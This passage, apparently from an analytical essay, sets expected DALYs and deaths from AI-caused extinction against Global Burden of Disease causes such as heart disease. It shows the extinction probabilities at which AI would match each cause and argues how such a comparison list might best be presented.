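1 − (1 − 0.00042)^100 = 4.1%

In a population of 8.3 billion, 8.91 million expected deaths a year corresponds to an annual extinction probability of 0.107% (8.91 million ÷ 8.3 billion), or 10.2% per century. The figures for all cardiovascular disease use the 437 million DALYs from *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Cardiovascular Diseases and Risk Factors* (2025).

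| Cause | DALYs per death | Matching probability per century, by DALYs | Matching probability per century, by deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 22 | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Neonatal disorders | 104 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Stroke | 23 | 3.4% | 7.9% |
| Lower respiratory infections | 39 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Diabetes | 45 | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Road injuries | 56 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| COPD | 22 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
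| Low back pain | No deaths | 1.5% | None |
| Malaria | 77 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| HIV/AIDS | 54 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Tuberculosis | 43 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Dementias | 18 | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| All cardiovascular disease | 23 | 9.1% | 20.6% |
| All causes | 47 | 46% | 52% |

If AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction this century, it would rank above heart disease by DALYs but third by deaths, after heart disease and stroke. If an AI catastrophe would instead kill half of humanity on average, its probability would have to be about 8% per century to match heart disease by DALYs.

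### Why AI ranks higher by DALYs than by deaths

Extinction would kill everyone alive, whose average age is about 34. The average age at death in 2023 was 63.4, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. Heart disease mostly kills people older than that. It accounts for 182.6 million YLL and 8.91 million deaths, or 20.5 years lost per death, which is about the remaining life expectancy at age 71 in the GBD's reference life table. Each extinction death would mean 55.3 years lost, so extinction would match heart disease in DALYs with far fewer expected deaths.

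Measuring in DALYs instead of deaths makes extinction risk smaller relative to causes that kill the young. A newborn who dies loses about 90 years of life, more than the average person would lose in an extinction, so a 2% chance of extinction per century would cause more expected deaths than neonatal disorders but only a little over half as many DALYs. Road injuries cause almost the same number of DALYs per death as extinction would, so the same extinction probability matches them on both measures.

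Age explains only part of the pattern, because DALYs also include YLD, and extinction would add almost none. Diabetes causes just 23 YLL per death, not much more than heart disease, but people living with diabetes account for another 44 million YLD. This nearly doubles its DALYs and brings the extinction probability that matches its deaths close to the one that matches its DALYs.

The contrast between deaths and years of life lost (YLL) has grown as people live longer. Between 2000 and 2023, deaths worldwide rose by 18%, but YLL fell by 12%. The extinction probability needed to match all deaths has therefore risen, unless population growth is taken into account, while the probability needed to match all YLL has fallen.

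The average death resulted in 41 years of life lost (YLL) in 2000 and 30 in 2023, so an extinction death would now result in nearly twice as many YLL as an average death.

### How easily the rank moves

The 10th and 20th causes on the DALY list are only 11 million DALYs apart, so small changes of method can move AI several places. A 1% risk per century ranks 18th with the GBD's 55.3 years lost per death. With the world period table's 44.5 years, it would account for 37 million DALYs and rank 25th. With the WHO's 58 years, it would account for 48 million and rank 16th. Only the GBD's own table gives a fair rank. A 10% risk ranks first with any of the three tables.

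Even the figure of 55.3 years lost per death is slightly out of date, because it comes from the 2019 table, which gives about 89 years at birth. In the 2023 results, neonatal disorders average 89.9 YLL per death, and nearly all of those deaths happen soon after birth, so the newer table must give about a year more. If it adds a year at every age, the average extinction death means about 56.3 years of life lost. The AI figures also use the 2027 population, which is 2–3% larger than the 2023 population. Correcting for both would leave the AI DALYs nearly unchanged.

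The forecast period matters much more. These are the ranks for a 1% chance of extinction over three different periods:

| Period | Expected deaths per year | Rank by deaths | Expected DALYs per year | Rank by DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 834,000 | 18th | 46 million | 18th |
| 30 years | 2.8 million | 4th | 154 million | 4th |
| 10 years | 8.3 million | 2nd | 461 million | 1st |

Spreading a forecast evenly across the years it covers can also misrank AI for the current year. Spread this way, the 2022 AI experts' forecast of 3% by 2100 would place AI second by DALYs, but their separate forecast for 2030 implies 208,000 deaths and about 12 million DALYs a year, which is outside the top 25. The superforecasters' forecast for 2030 implies about 1,000 deaths a year, fewer than the 1,400 from African sleeping sickness in 2023.

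Merging or splitting the other causes also changes AI's rank. If all cardiovascular diseases are merged into one cause, the extinction probability needed to match the leading cause by DALYs rises from 4.1% to 9.1% per century. If stroke is split into its three Level 4 types, the largest has 3.3 million deaths, so the 2026 panel's figure for rapid progress, 5.1 million deaths, moves from third place to second.

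Among the 22 Level 2 groups, a 10% risk per century would rank third by deaths, behind cardiovascular disease (19.2 million) and cancers and other tumours (10.6 million). A 1% risk would account for fewer DALYs than at least 20 of the 22 groups, although it ranks 18th among the Level 3 causes, which are far more numerous. If AI were added to the three broad groups at Level 1, a 10% risk would rank third by DALYs, ahead of injuries (316 million) but behind the group that includes infectious and neonatal diseases (681 million).

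At a 10% extinction risk per century, AI would rank first by age-standardised death rate, although it ranks second by number of deaths. The GBD calculates age-standardised rates for a fixed mix of ages, so that places and years can be compared fairly. Heart disease has a rate of 99.8 deaths per 100,000 people. Extinction has the same death rate at every age, so standardising leaves AI's rate at 105 per 100,000.

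### When AI exceeds all causes combined

AI's expected DALYs would equal the GBD's total for all diseases and injuries combined at an annual extinction probability of 0.61%, which is 5.9% per decade or 46% per century. Expected deaths would equal the GBD's total at an annual probability of 0.72%, which is 7.0% per decade or 52% per century. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade exceeds both thresholds.

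Expected deaths from AI could equal the GBD's total, even though that total covers all deaths. With 60.0 million deaths among 8.3 billion people, an average person has a 0.72% chance of dying in a year. If the annual probability of extinction from AI were also 0.72%, that person would be as likely to die from AI in a given year as from everything else, although there would be a more than 99% chance that AI did not cause extinction that year.

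Extinction would take many more years of life per death than current causes do, but the DALY threshold is only slightly lower than the threshold for deaths because over a third of the GBD's DALY total is years lived with disability (YLD). Compared with years of life lost (YLL) alone, AI risk would match all causes combined at an extinction probability of about 33% per century.

If AI's expected DALYs were added to the GBD's total, AI would account for about 15% of the combined burden at an extinction risk of 10% per century. On Hubinger's estimate, it would account for at least 63%.

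### Recorded and expected burden

All these ranks are hypothetical, because the GBD covers only deaths that have already happened, and extinction has caused none.

Expected deaths from AI also have to be kept out of the GBD's total. Its researchers scale the results for separate causes to fit the total number of deaths, as *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Cardiovascular Diseases and Risk Factors* explains. If someone added 8.7 million expected deaths from AI before this step, the figure for every cause would have to shrink by about 13% to bring the total back to 60.0 million. The results would then leave out 1.1 million deaths from heart disease that did occur.

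COVID-19 jumped to first place in 2021 and fell to 20th by 2023, but the risk of a pandemic did not necessarily rise and fall with it. On a list of expected deaths, pandemics would have ranked near fourth place in 2018, 2021 and 2023, based on the 2.5 million deaths a year from Madhav and colleagues' simulations.

A long enough record would eventually show the average annual burden of pandemics, but not of extinction, because nobody would be left to record the only year in which the burden wasn't zero. In that year it would be 459 billion DALYs, or 164 times the total for 2023.

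Deaths from a smaller AI catastrophe would appear in the GBD's records, but perhaps not under AI. If an AI system helped someone release a virus, the deaths would probably be recorded under infectious disease.

Extinction risk from AI would also be missing from the GBD's separate list of risk factors, although AI might fit better there. The GBD researchers calculate a risk factor's burden as a share of the deaths and illness that its outcomes have already caused, and human extinction has caused none. The leading risk factor, high systolic blood pressure, accounts for 8.4% of all DALYs, or about 235 million. A 5% chance of extinction per century would match that burden.

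### Whether to use one list

The best argument for a combined list is that leaving a risk out can look like a judgement that it is zero. The GBD's researchers want their results to inform health priorities, but a government that relied only on recorded deaths would have seen no reason in 2018 to prepare for COVID-19. A combined list would also make it harder to call a risk negligible without saying how low its probability would have to be.

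The GBD's figures are also estimates, and some are very uncertain. The 95% uncertainty interval for malaria runs from 21.4 to 94.4 million DALYs, so malaria could rank anywhere from fifth to outside the top 25. The interval for dementia deaths runs from 0.5 to 5.4 million. Uncertainty alone is therefore a weak reason to exclude AI from a list that includes such estimates.

But the highest AI extinction forecast in the table of ranks implies over 200 times as many DALYs as the lowest, whereas the top of malaria's interval is about four times the bottom. More data on malaria deaths would narrow that interval, but none of the GBD's 55,761 sources on causes of death could narrow the range for AI. The study's scientific council considers data availability, among other things, before adding a cause. The five causes it approved in the 2023 round include electrocution and Crohn's disease, for which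 death records exist.

A single list would also be as easy to misread as the 2010 table of asteroids and malaria. Someone who saw AI just below heart disease could reasonably conclude that it had killed nearly 9 million people. A list that included AI should also include pandemics, nuclear war and every other possible disaster.

A list of expected deaths next year from every cause, including AI, pandemics and ordinary diseases, would avoid most of these problems. The causes could then add up to the total again, because every figure, including the total, would be a forecast. The figure for heart disease would hardly change. Heart disease deaths grew by about 1.5% a year between 2000 and 2023, and at that rate they would reach about 9.5 million in 2027.

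Even on such a list, AI's rank would depend mostly on whose forecast the compiler chose. A more informative list would leave AI unranked and show, beside each disease, the probability of extinction from AI at which AI's expected burden would equal that of the disease. For heart disease, this is 4.1% per century by DALYs and 10.2% by deaths.
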